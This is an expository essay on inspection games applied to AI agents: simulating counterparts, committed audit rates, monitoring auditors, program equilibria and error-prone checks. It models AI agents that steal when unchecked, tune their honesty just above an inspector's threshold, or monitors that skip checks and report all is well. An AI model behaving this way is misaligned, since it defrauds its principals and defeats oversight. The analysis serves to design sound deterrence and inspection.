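Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every simulation game in which the simulator sometimes simulates and sometimes does not, the value of the information gained equals the cost of simulating. They define this value as the average payoff the simulator would get by replying to each of the counterpart's actions separately, minus the best it can get with a single strategy chosen without knowing the action. The simulator would always simulate if the value were higher than the cost, and never if it were lower.

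In Alice's game, the value of the information is 100x as long as the AI steals less than 20% of the time. Above 20%, Alice would walk out if she knew nothing more, so a simulation helps her by finding the honest AIs, and these become rarer as x rises. The information is therefore worth most, $20,000, when x is exactly 20%. If a simulation costs more than that, Alice never buys one and there is no deal. Below that price, the equilibrium with deals looks like this:

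| Cost of a simulation | How often the AI steals | How often Alice simulates | Alice expects | Bobble expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Cheaper checks again reduce cheating and leave the inspection rate unchanged, and Kovařík and colleagues show that this pattern is general. Every simulation game has a finite number of breakpoints, which are costs at which the equilibria change abruptly. Between two breakpoints, an equilibrium can change with the cost only through the counterpart's probabilities, which change linearly. The simulator's strategy stays the same because it has to keep the counterpart indifferent, and the counterpart doesn't pay for simulations. Alice's game has breakpoints at 0 and $20,000. The maximum number of breakpoints grows at least exponentially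 with the number of actions.

Bobble's column shows that it gains $25,000 a deal by making its AI transparent enough for a simulation to cost less than $20,000, but gains nothing from reducing the cost further, because all further savings go to Alice. Developers may therefore do just enough to make their agents inspectable, unless customers can choose between several developers and prefer the one whose agents are easiest to check.

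### When cheap simulation helps both sides

If Bobble could publicly commit its AI to a course of action before Alice decided, it would commit the AI to being honest, Alice would hand over her money, and both would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. Kovařík and colleagues call any game with this property a generalised trust game. The only obstacle to cooperation in such a game is that the simulator cannot trust its counterpart.

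They prove that in every generalised trust game, if simulating the counterpart reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, allowing simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation. The one technical condition is that when several replies to an action are equally good for the simulator, the counterpart must get the same payoff from each.

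The proof follows the pattern of Alice's game. The counterpart usually takes the action it would have liked to commit to, and occasionally departs from it. The simulator simulates with a fixed probability and otherwise trusts. As the cost of simulation approaches zero, the rate of departures also approaches zero, and both players' payoffs approach what they would have received if the counterpart had openly committed to that action. Simulation thus largely replaces a promise that the counterpart cannot make credible. But the theorem guarantees only that the better equilibrium exists. The old equilibria may remain alongside it, as the no-deal equilibrium does in Alice's game.

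### When the ability to simulate does harm

Outside this class, the option to simulate can hurt either player or both. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can hurt the simulated player but never help it. The simulator can also end up worse off, even when simulation is free and optional. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, the counterpart can play soft or hard. Soft gives it a higher payoff whatever the simulator does, so without simulation it plays soft and earns 1, while the simulator earns 2. But if the counterpart expects the simulator to read its choice, it can gain by playing hard, because the simulator will see that the decision is already made and give way. The counterpart then earns 2 and the simulator 1.

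In another example, the harm falls on both players. Two partners consider starting a business that would earn each of them 100. The second partner will keep the profits in an account with a four-letter password, which the first can try to guess. A correct guess would give the first partner 200 and the second −10, while a wrong guess would send the first to prison, with a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation the first partner doesn't try, and the business goes ahead.

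Now suppose the first partner can simulate the second at little cost and learn everything the second will do, including the choice of password. The first partner could then easily steal the profits. The second partner expects this and almost always refuses to join, so the business rarely starts and both usually lose 100. The second partner still joins occasionally, since otherwise there would be nothing to steal and no reason to simulate. If a simulation costs 1, the condition on the value of information implies that the business starts 1% of the time. Both partners would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use.

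The first partner in this example was trustworthy until it could simulate. An AI agent's code may contain passwords, and it may reveal the highest price the agent would pay or when it would give up a negotiation. An inspection deep enough to detect planned cheating may also give the inspector the means to cheat.

Sometimes an intermediate simulation cost works best. Kovařík and colleagues combine the password game with a guessing game heavily biased in Bob's favour, let Bob choose which to play, and allow both players to opt out. Without simulation, Bob would choose the biased game, so Alice opts out. If simulation is free, Alice would win the biased game and also steal Bob's profits in the password game, so Bob opts out. At a cost of 101, simulation is slightly too expensive to use just to steal 100, but still worth using against the biased game, where 300 is at stake. In equilibrium, Alice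 simulates about a quarter of the time, Bob chooses the biased game less than 1% of the time, and they earn roughly 100 and 75.

There is no simple test for whether simulation will help or harm. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, deciding whether simulation creates a new equilibrium at least as good for both players as every old one is co-NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as games grow. The problem is easier when no two payoffs are equal and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. Each player then mixes at most two actions, and a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. The designer of a platform for AI agents could therefore often check whether an inspection tool would help before introducing it.

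### When a simulation reveals only probabilities

So far, Alice has been able to learn exactly what the AI will do by simulating it. But an agent built on a language model may make random choices that nobody else can reproduce, so running a copy shows how the agent might behave, but not necessarily how it will behave this time.

In the 2024 follow-up, Kovařík and colleagues study simulations that reveal only the probability of each move the counterpart might make, not the move itself. Their example is a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. An opponent that can see the robot's next move wins every round, but knowing only the probabilities gives it no advantage.

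Their trust game has slightly different numbers. Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000, which his robot will invest. If the robot is honest, it makes a $40,000 profit, which Alice and Bob split. If it is dishonest, Bob keeps the $100,000. A simulation costs Alice $2,000. If the simulation revealed the robot's actual decision, the usual formulas would apply. The robot would steal 2% of the time ($2,000/$100,000) and Alice would simulate 80% of the time ($80,000/$100,000). Alice would expect to gain $17,600 and Bob $20,000.

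Now suppose Alice learns only how likely the robot is to be honest. If Bob plans to submit a robot that is always honest, he can do better with one that is honest 99% of the time. Alice would still trust it after a simulation, because she would expect to gain $18,800. The same reasoning leads Bob to 98%, then 97%, and so on. If the robot is honest with probability p, Alice's expected gain from trusting it is 20p − 100(1 − p) thousand dollars. This is zero when p is 100/120, so Bob can reduce the robot's honesty to about 83% before she walks out.

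By the time Alice decides whether to trust the robot, she has already spent $2,000 on the simulation and can't get it back by walking out. She therefore trusts any robot from which she expects to gain anything at all, so he has no need to stop at 102/120, or 85%, where she would still earn back the $2,000.

Once Bob has lowered the robot's probability of acting honestly to 100/120, simulation is useless to Alice, because she pays $2,000 and at best finds a robot from which she can expect to gain nothing. She therefore stops simulating. Bob then does best with a robot that always steals, so Alice walks out and there is no deal. Randomising cannot restore the deal because of the condition on the value of information. Alice would sometimes pay for a simulation only if it sometimes found a robot that was clearly worth trusting, and Bob never has a reason to submit one.

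This doesn't happen when a simulation reveals the robot's actual decision, because Alice then refuses the robot exactly when it would have stolen. It also wouldn't happen if Alice could commit in advance to rejecting any robot that is less than 95% honest. She can't do that in this model, so she has to trust a robot that is 84% honest. The next section shows how much an inspector gains by committing in advance.

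### How partial trust restores the deal

Alice can respond to what she finds only with full trust or none, so Bob can make the robot less honest without losing anything until she switches from one to the other. Kovařík and colleagues therefore give her an option in between. She could, for example, secretly register the business in a jurisdiction with higher taxes but safer banks. Both sides would then earn less from honest work, but a dishonest robot could steal much less. The payoffs are again in thousands of dollars.

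| | The robot is honest | The robot steals |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | Alice: 20, Bob: 20 | Alice: −100, Bob: 100 |
| Partial trust | Alice: 10, Bob: 10 | Alice: −25, Bob: 25 |
| Walking out | Alice: 0, Bob: 0 | Alice: 0, Bob: 0 |

After a simulation, Alice now compares 20p − 100(1 − p) from full trust with 10p − 25(1 − p) from partial trust. They are equal when 85p = 75, so full trust is her best reply as long as the robot is honest at least 75/85 (about 88%) of the time. A robot at that threshold earns Bob about $29,400 if Alice trusts it fully. If he made it any less honest, she would switch to partial trust and his earnings would fall to about $11,800. He therefore stops at 75/85, where Alice still expects to gain about $5,900. That is more than the $2,000 a simulation costs, so simulating can pay again.

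With these payoffs, Bob usually submits the 88% robot in the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, but 8% of the time he submits one that always steals. Alice simulates the robot about 31% of the time, and then either trusts it fully or walks out. Otherwise, she trusts it partially. Alice expects about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200, whereas both would expect nothing without simulation.

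The 8% is again c/r, here 2/25, because simulating costs 2 and foreseeing a certain theft saves Alice the 25 she would have lost under partial trust. She checks much less often than the 80% she needed when simulations revealed the robot's decision, partly because Bob can now gain from a simulation too. If Alice checks and finds the 88% robot, she moves from partial to full trust and Bob earns more, so he wants her to check whenever he has submitted that robot.

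Both players would still do better if Bob had no hidden source of randomness, because they could then expect $17,600 and $20,000, as before. On these numbers, both would benefit if their platform made every robot take its random numbers from a source that an inspector could also read. Alice would also save effort, because an inspector that can only run copies has to estimate the robot's probabilities, and it needs several hundred runs to distinguish reliably between a robot that is honest 83% of the time and one that is honest 88% of the time.

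Partial trust must reduce Alice's risk by more than it reduces her gain. In the example, full trust gives her 20 for every 100 she risks, while partial trust gives her 10 for every 25. If she simply lent Bob half as much, she would gain 10 and risk 50, the same ratio as under full trust, and the threshold would return to 100/120. She could get the same average result by tossing a coin between full trust and walking out. Kovařík and colleagues prove that partial trust makes simulation worthwhile for both sides if some option has a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust, and if Bob earns enough under full trust that he doesn't settle for less. Insurance that only Alice pays for would protect her against theft, but Bob would earn no less when she relied on it, so he would have no reason to keep his robot honest enough for full trust.

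### When the counterpart can see how far the inspector trusts it

Alice also has to hide her level of trust. If the robot could tell when she trusted it only partially, it could steal every time she did and be honest 100/120 of the time when she trusted it fully. Partial trust would then be worthless to her, and the deal would collapse as before.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general theorem that simulations revealing only the probabilities of a counterpart's actions cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both players than those of the original game. The theorem assumes that the counterpart sees what the simulator does before it acts, and never picks a response if another would be better for both. Such a counterpart can plan the harshest possible response to every action by the simulator except one, and respond to that one just well enough for the simulator to do no worse than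 it could have guaranteed itself anyway. The simulator could not gain from learning this plan, so it has no reason to spend resources on a simulation.

The theorem applies to the simple trust game, because the robot's decision matters only after Alice has trusted it. It probably also applies to many deals between AI agents, since an agent usually sees the job and its access before it starts work. Restricting the agent's permissions would not count as hidden partial trust, because the agent can see them. A client could come closer to hidden partial trust by withholding the files that a thief would value most, without revealing that they exist, and paying the agent a share of the smaller profit.

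Kovařík and colleagues find two further kinds of game in which knowing the probabilities still helps. In the first, the players have to agree on how to work together before they decide whether to trust each other. In one example, Alice gets 1 if she opts out at the start, but at least 9 if she and Bob settle on the same project, even if she then declines to trust him. Bob can use up whatever she would gain by trusting him, but not what she gains from choosing the same project. She can therefore gain more by simulating his robot to learn which project it has chosen than she gives up to run the simulation. Their theorem requires that Alice and Bob prefer different projects, and that Bob does badly enough if they settle on a project and Alice then refuses to trust him.

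The other kind of game involves privacy, as in the password example. A simulation that reveals only probabilities shows that the second partner will choose a password at random, but not which one, so the money is safe and the partners can still work together. Kovařík and colleagues build a game that combines privacy with partial trust. Bob refuses to take part if Alice can foresee his exact choices, but if she can see only his probabilities, an equilibrium exists in which both profit.

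## Announcing the inspection rate in advance

Alice lost her deal with Bob because she could not promise to turn away a robot that was slightly dishonest. An inspector can also gain by making a promise about how often it will check. In every game so far, the inspector has chosen its inspection rate in secret. In Maschler's version, it announces the rate first, and the counterpart knows the rate when it chooses what to do. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) says that various international safeguards systems use the same principle, with the inspector telling the inspectee its procedures beforehand.

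### What the inspector gains by going first

Suppose A publishes an inspection rate of 20% and cannot change it afterwards. B's expected payoff is 0 whether it cheats or not, as it was when A chose in secret. But B then had to cheat in 5% of deals, because otherwise A would have stopped checking. Now A cannot stop, so B can be honest every time. A loses only the 2 it spends on each check, which at a 20% rate averages 0.40 a deal, compared with 2.50 without the announcement.

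When A announces an inspection rate of 20%, B does equally well on average by cheating or being honest. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose what suits the inspector, and he noted that the inspector could do almost as well without this assumption by checking slightly more often. At 20.1%, B loses 0.1 on average by cheating, and A loses 0.402 per deal. In 1991 Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir turned this into an equilibrium argument. If B cheated when the rate was exactly 20%, A would announce a slightly higher rate, so the only stable outcome is a rate of 20% and an honest B. Von Stengel gives a short proof for any game with the same pattern of incentives, as long as the inspector prefers honesty to cheating at the rate that leaves the inspectee indifferent.

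A loses heavily if it announces too low a rate. At 19%, B cheats every time and A loses about 43 a deal, while at 21% B is honest and A loses 0.42. An inspector that is unsure how much its counterpart would gain should therefore announce a rate well above its best guess at the lowest rate that would deter cheating. At 30%, A loses only 0.60 a deal, and the rate would still deter B if cheating brought in 30 instead of 20.

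Alice benefits in the same way. If she publicly commits to simulating Bobble's AI five times in six and trusting it otherwise, she makes $25,000 on every deal and spends an average of $5,833 on simulations. That leaves her about $19,200, compared with $16,250 when she chose in secret. Bobble still gets $25,000. If she commits to simulating slightly more often than that, the announcement also removes the equilibrium in which nobody deals, because honesty is then Bobble's best choice whatever it previously believed about her.

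Alice gains even more in the version where a simulation reveals only how likely Bob's robot is to be honest. In that version, secret inspection left both of them with nothing unless Alice could trust the robot partially. Suppose she commits to simulating 80% of the time and to rejecting any robot that is less than completely honest. Bob's best option is then to submit a completely honest robot, and Alice expects $18,400 and Bob $20,000. This works only if she is willing to reject even a robot that is honest 99% of the time.

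These gains illustrate a general result. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) find that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy gets at least as much in equilibrium as it would if both players chose at the same time. Being able to simulate the other player carries no such guarantee, and in some of the earlier examples it hurt the player who could do it. Kovařík and colleagues compare simulating to paying for the other player to be able to commit, which helps explain the difference.

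### Why heavier penalties help again

When A chose in secret, doubling the penalty halved the inspection rate but left A's average loss at 2.50. Once A commits to the deterrence rate, g/f, B doesn't cheat, so A loses only c for each inspection, or c × g/f on average. A heavier penalty therefore lowers both the inspection rate and A's average loss.

| Change to the example | A's loss per deal, rate chosen in secret | A's loss per deal, rate announced |
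|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| The penalty doubles to 200 | 2.50 | 0.20 |
| The price of a check halves to 1 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| A platform pays B 5 for each honest deal | 2.50 | 0.30 |
| A recovers its whole loss when it catches B | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Announcing the rate in advance reverses Tsebelis's advice, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen showed in correcting him. An inspector that can commit to a rate gains nothing from a more valuable catch, because it never catches anyone, but penalties and rewards for the inspectee let it inspect less often. Becker's view of deterrence also becomes accurate, because A has now fixed the chance of detection.

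### Keeping a promise to make checks that find nothing

After the announcement, B is honest and A knows it, so every inspection looks like a waste to A because it costs 2 and finds nothing. A would save 0.40 a deal by secretly skipping the checks, and B would notice only if it could observe whether A was checking. If B expects A to skip them, it will not believe the announcement, and both sides are back in the game with secret choices.

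Leadership therefore requires evidence that A sticks to its rate. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel that decides, with a probability anyone can verify, whether to inspect. Software can do the same with standard cryptography. Before a batch of deals, A picks a secret number and publishes a hash of it, which commits A to the number without revealing it. B then supplies its own number, so that A can't choose a secret that happens to produce no checks. A public rule turns the two numbers into a list of deliveries to check, which only A can work out while the deals are going on. Afterwards A reveals its secret, and B can confirm that the list followed the rule.

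A publishes the inspection rate but has to keep the list of inspections hidden until the work is done. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) models an auditor that commits to its whole policy before the auditee decides how to report. It distinguishes between an auditee that knows the actual schedule of audits and one that knows the random policy but not the resulting schedule. Only disclosing the policy without the schedule would deter B.

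A does not have to promise an exact rate. Promising to check at least 20.1% of deliveries is enough, because A will then choose the lowest rate it has allowed itself. Promising to check at most 30% achieves nothing, because that still allows the old equilibrium at 20%. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* examines such partial promises in general. If the leader's possible promises divide its options into separate intervals, the leader does no worse than it could without commitment and no better than it could with full commitment. With other kinds of partial promise, it may do worse than it would without any commitment.

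A fixed rate can also waste inspections, even when everybody believes it. *Commitment versus Flexibility* discusses an environmental agency that can either commit to a strict, uniform enforcement policy or decide how hard to investigate after seeing the size of a spill. The uniform policy deters polluters but involves too much enforcement. For A, a uniform 20% means checking routine deliveries as often as suspicious-looking ones. A can avoid some of this waste by announcing a rule for how its rate will respond to warning signs, but B then has to be able to verify the whole rule.

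### When the counterpart sees the promise imperfectly

The economist Kyle Bagwell raised a deeper objection in his 1995 paper *Commitment and Observability in Games*. He showed that a first mover can lose its whole advantage if the other side observes its choice with even slight errors. Suppose B has worked out A's interests and is certain that A has chosen an inspection rate of 20%. If B then receives a report that A is checking nobody, B will assume the report is wrong. But if B ignores reports, A's actual rate has no influence on B, and A has no reason to check more often than it would in secret. The old equilibrium, in which B cheats in 5% of deals and A loses 2.50, therefore remains an equilibrium with any amount of error in the reports.

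Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell had considered only equilibria in which the leader does not randomise. If the leader can randomise its commitment, there is also an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, and it gets closer as the noise shrinks. They also gave reasons to expect players to settle on this equilibrium.

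In a small version of the example, A can choose only between checking 25% of deliveries and checking none, and B receives a report of the choice that is right 99% of the time. A cannot choose 25% with certainty, for Bagwell's reason. In the only equilibrium, it chooses no checks about once in 400 deals. That is often enough that a report of no checks is correct 20% of the time, which makes B indifferent between honesty and cheating. B cheats after about 1% of these reports. A loses 0.504 a deal on average, compared with 0.500 if B saw its choice perfectly.

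Such slight noise does almost no harm to A here, so Bagwell's objection seems to matter mainly where the counterpart learns the inspection rate poorly. That is the case when an agent has to infer the rate from a handful of earlier deals, but not when it can verify the draws or read the inspector's code.

### Keeping a hired monitor honest

Verifiable draws show which deliveries A should have checked, but not whether anyone checked them properly. This problem is worst when A pays somebody else to inspect. An auditor that receives 2 for each check can keep the money without inspecting anything and report that all is well, and the report will nearly always be right because B is honest.

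In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), David Rahman proposes creating violations for the monitor to find. In his model the employer sometimes secretly asks a worker to shirk, and pays the monitor according to whether its report matches the secret instruction. The monitor cannot tell which cases are tests, so it has to look at all of them.

A's owner could do something similar by planting faults in some of the deliveries it sends for checking. If the auditor loses 40 for missing a planted fault and 2 for doing a proper check, the owner needs to plant faults in at least 2/40, or 5%, of those deliveries. B had to cheat at the same rate when A chose in secret, because checking is worthwhile only if there is sometimes something to find. It is much better for the owner to supply the faults, since it knows where they are and can remove them. If one delivery in five goes to the auditor, the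 owner has to plant a fault in only one delivery in a hundred overall. The faults have to resemble real cheating, though, since an auditor that can recognise them at a glance can skip the rest of the work.

### Source code that carries the promise

If B can read A's code, it can see how often A will inspect. A doesn't need to announce the rate, and it can't inspect at a different rate without changing its code. The ε-grounded FairBot, a program Caspar Oesterheld introduced in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), works as this kind of inspector, although he didn't design it as one.

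*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program in three lines of pseudocode. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and does whatever the opponent did in the simulation. In the terms used here, it trusts its opponent without checking with probability ε and inspects with probability 1 − ε. Unlike a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, it cooperates with any program that cooperates in return.

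In a donation game where each player can give up 1 to provide the other with 3, a program that always cooperates with the FairBot receives 3 and gives up 1, so it earns 2. A program that always defects receives 3 only when the FairBot doesn't simulate it, which happens with probability ε, so it earns 3ε on average. Defecting earns no more than cooperating if 3ε is at most 2, so the FairBot deters a pure defector if it simulates at least one third of the time. The usual formula, g/f, also gives 1/3, because the gain from cheating (g) is 3 − 2 = 1 and the penalty (f) is the 3 that an exposed defector doesn't receive.

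The FairBot also handles the hidden randomness that ruined the deal between Alice and Bob. It copies a single simulated move, so if an opponent cooperates 90% of the time, the FairBot cooperates after only 90% of its simulations. As long as the FairBot simulates more than a third of the time, the opponent earns less the more often it defects. This works because the FairBot's code makes it copy the simulated move even when another move would earn it more.

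When two FairBots meet, each may simulate the other, which may in turn simulate the first, and so on. At every level, the program has a probability ε of cooperating outright, which ends the chain, and each level above then copies that cooperation. Counting the program's own run as the first call, the chain averages 1/ε calls, which is 1.5 when ε is 2/3 and 100 when ε is 1/100.

With more players, the expected number of calls in the chain can become infinite. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that if a program simulates two others, each with probability 1 − ε, every call leads to 2 − 2ε new calls on average. If ε is 2/3, each call leads to an average of two thirds of a new call, and the expected total is three. If ε is 1/2 or less, each call leads to at least one new call on average, and the expected total is infinite.

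Theorists who assume that simulation doesn't reduce an owner's payoff can make ε as small as they like. If each call does reduce it, the best ε is the largest one that still deters defection, which here is just under 2/3. Two FairBots are also no longer in equilibrium, because an owner who expects to meet a FairBot does better to submit a program that always cooperates, which earns the same 2 without running any simulations.

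Readable code solves this problem only if one owner publishes first. Suppose each simulation lowers the simulating program's payoff by 0.1. If both owners choose their programs at the same time and only the first program can simulate, the usual formulas apply. Simulating a defector saves the first program the 1 it would have given away, so the second program defects 10% of the time and the first owner's payoff is 1.7. If the first owner instead publishes a program that simulates slightly more than a third of the time, and the second owner chooses after reading it, the second will submit a program that always cooperates. The first owner's payoff is then about 1.97. It is therefore not enough for the other program to be able to read the code. Whoever decides how that program will behave must read the code before deciding and be sure that it is the code that will run.

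### Audit policies for many agents and many kinds of claim

A and B have one rule and one way to break it. Several 2026 papers study inspectors that commit to a policy for a whole population of agents that can make different false claims and have different amounts to gain.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) considers a principal, such as a benefits agency, that announces how often it will audit each type of claim before agents decide what to claim. Suppose agents bill for jobs worth 10, 20 or 40, and an agent caught overstating a job pays five times the amount it claimed. To stop an agent with a job worth 10 from billing 20, the principal has to audit slightly more than 10/100, or 10%, of bills for 20. For bills of 40, the threshold is 30/200, or 15%. Bills of 10 need no audits, because nobody gains by claiming the smallest amount.

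Das and colleagues assume that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal, instead of assuming that indifferent agents will be honest. In one of their examples, half of the agents are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and those entitled to 1 gain nothing by claiming 2 once the principal audits 25% of claims to 2. The principal earns nearly 1.875 per agent at a rate just above 25%, but only 0.25 at exactly 25%, because all the agents entitled to 1 may then lie. No rate is best, because the principal can always do slightly better by moving closer to 25% without reaching it. In practice, an inspector should add a small margin above the threshold, which is the "hair more" in A's announcement.

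Deterring every false claim may cost more than it saves. Das and colleagues find that, whatever rates the principal announces, agents entitled to more than some threshold are honest, and those entitled to less all make whichever false claim pays best. The principal therefore only has to compare policies that differ in the threshold and in which false claim pays best. With 100 sizes of claim, there are about 10,000 such policies, few enough for a computer to try them all. If the principal does not know the mix of agents, it can learn from round to round, and its average shortfall shrinks towards zero. Das and colleagues also prove that heavier penalties and cheaper audits can never make the principal worse off, which extends the result for A and B to a much larger class of games.

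They show that a principal gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the overall mix of claims it receives, given some technical assumptions and agents too small to affect that mix. Adjusting the rate to each agent's own record can still help. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies companies that run AI models on behalf of others and put up a deposit against cheating. Each provider's audit rate depends on a suspicion score, which fades to zero if the provider stays honest. In the paper's example, the deposit is too small for any constant audit rate to deter cheating, but a rate that responds to suspicion does deter it. The two results are compatible because a provider that cheats raises its own audit rate, whereas a single claimant can't change the overall mix of claims.

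*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models agents trying to pass a test, such as loan applicants. In its example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake its income for 0.3 or fake its assets for 0.2, and getting caught leaves it 2 worse off than getting accepted. If the lender checks each item 5% of the time, the expected penalty adds 0.1 to the cost of faking, so the applicant fakes its assets. At 40% the penalty adds 0.8, and the applicant earns the credential. The paper's formula implies that checking assets 20% of the time and income 15% of the time would be enough. A client that chooses between AI agents by their test scores and references could set its checks in the same way, checking most often whatever is easiest to fake compared with doing the real work.

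When applicants differ in how much they have to lose, the best single audit rate deters only some of them from cheating, so some remaining cheating does not show that the policy is bad. A computer can usually find the best set of inspection rates in a reasonable time. The problem becomes very hard when agents can cheat through overlapping combinations of items and the inspector has a fixed cap on inspections, but replacing the cap with a price per inspection makes it manageable again.

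The agents in this model respond only to the detection rate multiplied by what they lose when caught. An inspector that could raise the penalty without limit could therefore deter them with fewer and fewer checks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume a legal cap on penalties. They find that, within this cap, a firm that loses nothing by wrongly accusing an honest applicant prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a social planner that counts the harm to the accused prefers milder penalties and more checks.

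## Inspections that miss violations or raise false alarms

Every check so far has given the right answer, except in the simulations of Bob's robot, which left its random choices hidden. Real checks on agents are sometimes wrong. The detection probability, d, is the chance that an inspection finds a violation when there is one. The false-alarm rate, a, is the chance that an inspection reports a violation when the counterpart complied.

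### How often to check when checks make mistakes

Suppose A announces its inspection rate, as in the last section, but its checks catch only 80% of cheats. If A checks with probability y, B expects 20 − 80y from cheating instead of 20 − 100y. B's expected gain from cheating then falls to zero at an inspection rate of 25% instead of 20%.

Now suppose A's checks also accuse an honest agent 5% of the time, and a wrongly accused B suffers the same penalty of 100 as a caught cheat. It ends up at −100, lower than a caught cheat's −80, because it has also done the work. An honest B now expects −5y instead of 0. Honesty and cheating are equally good when 20 − 80y = −5y, so A has to check 20/75 of deliveries, or about 26.7%. In letters, the deterrence rate is

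y = g/((d − a)f)

The false-alarm rate is subtracted because B is deterred only by how much cheating raises its chance of being accused. If A accused honest and dishonest agents equally often, behaving honestly would not lower B's chance of being penalized.

| Detection probability d | False-alarm rate a | Deterrence rate | A spends on checks, per deal | An honest B loses, per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
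| 100% | 0% | 20% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 80% | 0% | 25% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 5% | 26.7% | 0.53 | 1.33 |
| 60% | 1% | 33.9% | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 5% | 80% | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| 20% | 5% | None | – | – |

In the last row, d − a is 15%, which is less than the 20% for g/f, so B would do better to cheat even if A checked every delivery. To deter B, A needs to use a better test, raise the penalty or reduce what B gains by cheating. With a penalty of 200, for example, the same test would deter B if A checked 67% of deliveries.

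The last column shows an honest agent's expected loss from false accusations. At the deterrence rate it equals ag/(d − a), so it does not depend on the penalty f. Doubling the penalty halves the number of inspections, which saves A money and halves the number of false accusations, but each accusation does twice the damage, so an honest B is no better off.

A's spending on checks hardly reflects this harm, so A may choose the wrong test. A spends 0.53 a deal with the stricter test, which catches 80% of cheats and accuses 5% of honest agents, and 0.68 with the milder test in the fourth row. Adding an honest B's losses brings the pair's total to 1.87 a deal for the stricter test and 1.02 for the milder one. A might end up paying for the difference anyway, since a B that expects to lose 1.33 a deal to false accusations will want a higher price for its work.

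Reviewing each accusation also helps. If an appeal clears an innocent B quickly, so that B loses 10 from a false alarm instead of 100, A needs to check only 25.2% of deliveries, and an honest B loses about 0.13 on average.

When A chooses its inspection rate in secret, unreliable checks increase both inspection and cheating. A check saves A 40 only if it catches the cheat, so when d is 80%, the equilibrium cheating rate rises from 2/40, or 5%, to 2/32, or 6.25%. If A also loses 10 in disrupted work from each false alarm, and the false-alarm rate is 5%, cheating rises to 7.7%.

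Avenhaus finds that false alarms can have a more drastic effect in his treaty model, where inspecting costs nothing. Without false alarms, and with a detection probability above g/f, the inspector can always inspect and the state complies. If inspections sometimes produce false alarms, and these harm the inspector as well as the state, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium. If the state always complied, any alarm would be false, so the inspector would prefer not to inspect. The harm from false alarms therefore has the same effect as an inspection cost, and the state violates the treaty with some probability, as B does.

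His remedy is another form of inspector leadership. The inspector always inspects, but it announces how sensitive its alarm will be. A more sensitive alarm detects more violations but also leads to more false accusations. In equilibrium, the inspector announces the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters violations, and the state complies.

### A statistical test inside a game

So far we have treated d and a as fixed numbers, but an inspector usually has some control over them. In nuclear material accountancy, the amount a plant should hold is its opening stock plus arrivals minus departures. Inspectors subtract the amount they measure at the end from this figure and call the difference "material unaccounted for". They have to decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm.

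Suppose the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 kg, and a thief would take 8 kg of plutonium. An alarm set at 4.9 kg detects the theft 85% of the time and goes off at an honest plant 5% of the time. At 7 kg the figures are 63% and 1%, and at 9.3 kg they are 34% and 0.1%. An inspector that only wanted to inspect as rarely as possible would set the alarm at 4 kg, where the gap between the detection rate d and the false alarm rate a is widest, but the alarm would then go off at an honest plant 9% of the time.

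Changing the alarm threshold cannot make up for poor measurement. If the standard deviation were 8 kg instead of 3 kg, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect the theft only 9% of the time.

An operator who steals can also choose how to do it, for instance all at once or a little each month, so the problem is a game as well as a statistical one. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, show that it can be split into two games if neither side cares how soon the theft is detected. In the inner game, the false-alarm rate is fixed. The inspector looks for the test most likely to detect a theft, and the operator looks for the way of stealing least likely to be detected. Their interests are directly opposed, so this game is zero-sum, and its solution gives a detection probability for each false-alarm rate. The outer game, which isn't zero-sum, determines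 the false-alarm rate and how often the operator steals.

The separation is useful because the only payoff in the inner game is the chance of detection. A statistician can design the best test without knowing what a state would gain from a bomb or lose from sanctions. People are likely to disagree about those gains and losses, which affect only the choice of the false-alarm rate.

Avenhaus had solved the inner game in 1986 with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics about choosing between two precisely stated explanations of some data. Here the explanations are honesty and one particular plan of theft. By the lemma, an inspector with a fixed false-alarm rate detects theft most often by raising the alarm when the data are sufficiently more probable under that plan than under honesty. The lemma requires a specific plan, and in this game that plan is the one that is hardest to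 detect.

When measurement errors are normally distributed, the resulting test adds up the material unaccounted for over all periods and raises an alarm if the total is too large. Each period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock, so errors in measuring the stocks in between cancel out. Spreading the theft over time doesn't help the thief, because the total is the same.

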